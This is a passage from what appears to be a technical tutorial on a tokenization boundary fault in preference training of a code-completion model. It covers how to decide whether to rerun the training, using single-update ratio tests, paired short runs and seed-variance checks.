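The second team has trained a code-completion model on the 1,000 Python pairs from the invented audit, using the length-normalised loss with $\beta$ at 5. The typical response has eight tokens. The software encoded each prompt and response together, then split the result at the token count of the prompt encoded alone. In 301 pairs, only the chosen response merged with the prompt, as when a colon follows "def main()".

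The run should be repeated, even though this fault affects only 301 pairs, fewer than a third of the total. In those pairs, the mask hides the colon, and the chosen response follows the token "():" while the rejected one follows "()". In use, the model always continues from "()" because an editor sends the prompt without the colon. In the affected pairs, only rejected responses followed "()", and training made them less likely there.

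The new run should start from the checkpoint before preference training. Continuing from the affected model would keep what it learned from the fault, and many trainers would also use a copy of that model as the new reference. Encoding the prompt and response separately is the natural choice for the second run, since the editor sends unfinished lines and the server encodes them alone.

### Comparing two short runs

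A developer who is still unsure can begin with the single-update test that Dong and Qin designed, adapted to preference pairs. Starting each time from the same checkpoint, the developer trains for one update on a batch with the faulty encoding, on the same batch with the corrected encoding, and on a different batch with the corrected encoding. If $u$ and $v$ are two of the resulting changes in the model's parameters, the distance between them is

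$$c(u, v) = \frac{\lVert u - v \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert u \rVert + \lVert v \rVert\right)}$$

Dividing the average distance between the two encodings by the average distance between the two batches gives a ratio. A ratio near 1 means the encoding changes the update as much as new data would. A low ratio is encouraging, but a small shift that always points the same way can still add up over many batches. Given the alignment Dong and Qin measured for early splits, the shared direction would outweigh the random part after about seven batches, if that direction stayed the same as the model changed. They have not shown that the ratio predicts the quality of the finished model.

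The decisive test is to do two short training runs that differ only in the encoding, with the same starting model, seed, data and settings. A few thousand preference pairs may be enough. The developer can raise the share of affected pairs, for example from 5 per cent to half, to make an effect easier to see. If the two models still behave alike, the original run is probably sound. If they differ, the developer should repeat the comparison with the original share of affected pairs.

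For a fair comparison, batches should contain a fixed number of pairs, not tokens, so that both runs process the same pairs at each step. The comparison should exclude pairs close to the length limit, because the two encodings might truncate them differently. Any stored reference log-probabilities need to be recomputed for each encoding. Both runs should also train the same parameters as the original run. In the addition experiments, the ratio averaged 0.76 when Dong and Qin trained a small adapter and 0.51 when they trained the whole model.

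The first score compares the probabilities that the two models give to the first token of a good response. The developer sends held-out prompts to both models through the real server so that they receive the same tokens. It also helps to read the generated openings, because Xu and colleagues often saw an extra space, a skipped character or a different word with the same meaning after prompts that ended inside a token.

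The second score is the share of held-out pairs in which each model prefers the chosen response. Most of these pairs should have safe joins, where both encodings give the same tokens, so neither model has an advantage. Pairs of the affected type need a separate score, computed with the server's encoding for both models.

Suppose the models disagree on 120 of 2,000 held-out pairs, and the corrected model is right on 75 of them and the faulty one on 45. The difference of 30 pairs, or 1.5 percentage points, is larger than the difference of about 11 pairs that chance would typically produce among 120 disagreements. However, this calculation accounts only for the choice of test pairs, and training is also random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO on newly generated responses, reports averages and variances over several seeds for this reason. When Dong and Qin changed only the order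 of the data, the difference in final accuracy between two runs had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

A third short run, with the corrected encoding and a different data order, measures this variation in the developer's own setting. If it also differs from the first corrected run by about 1.5 points, the comparison gives no reason to repeat the original training. If it differs by only 0.2 points, the fault is the more likely cause of the earlier difference, and a second pair of runs with a new seed can confirm this before the team repeats the full training run.
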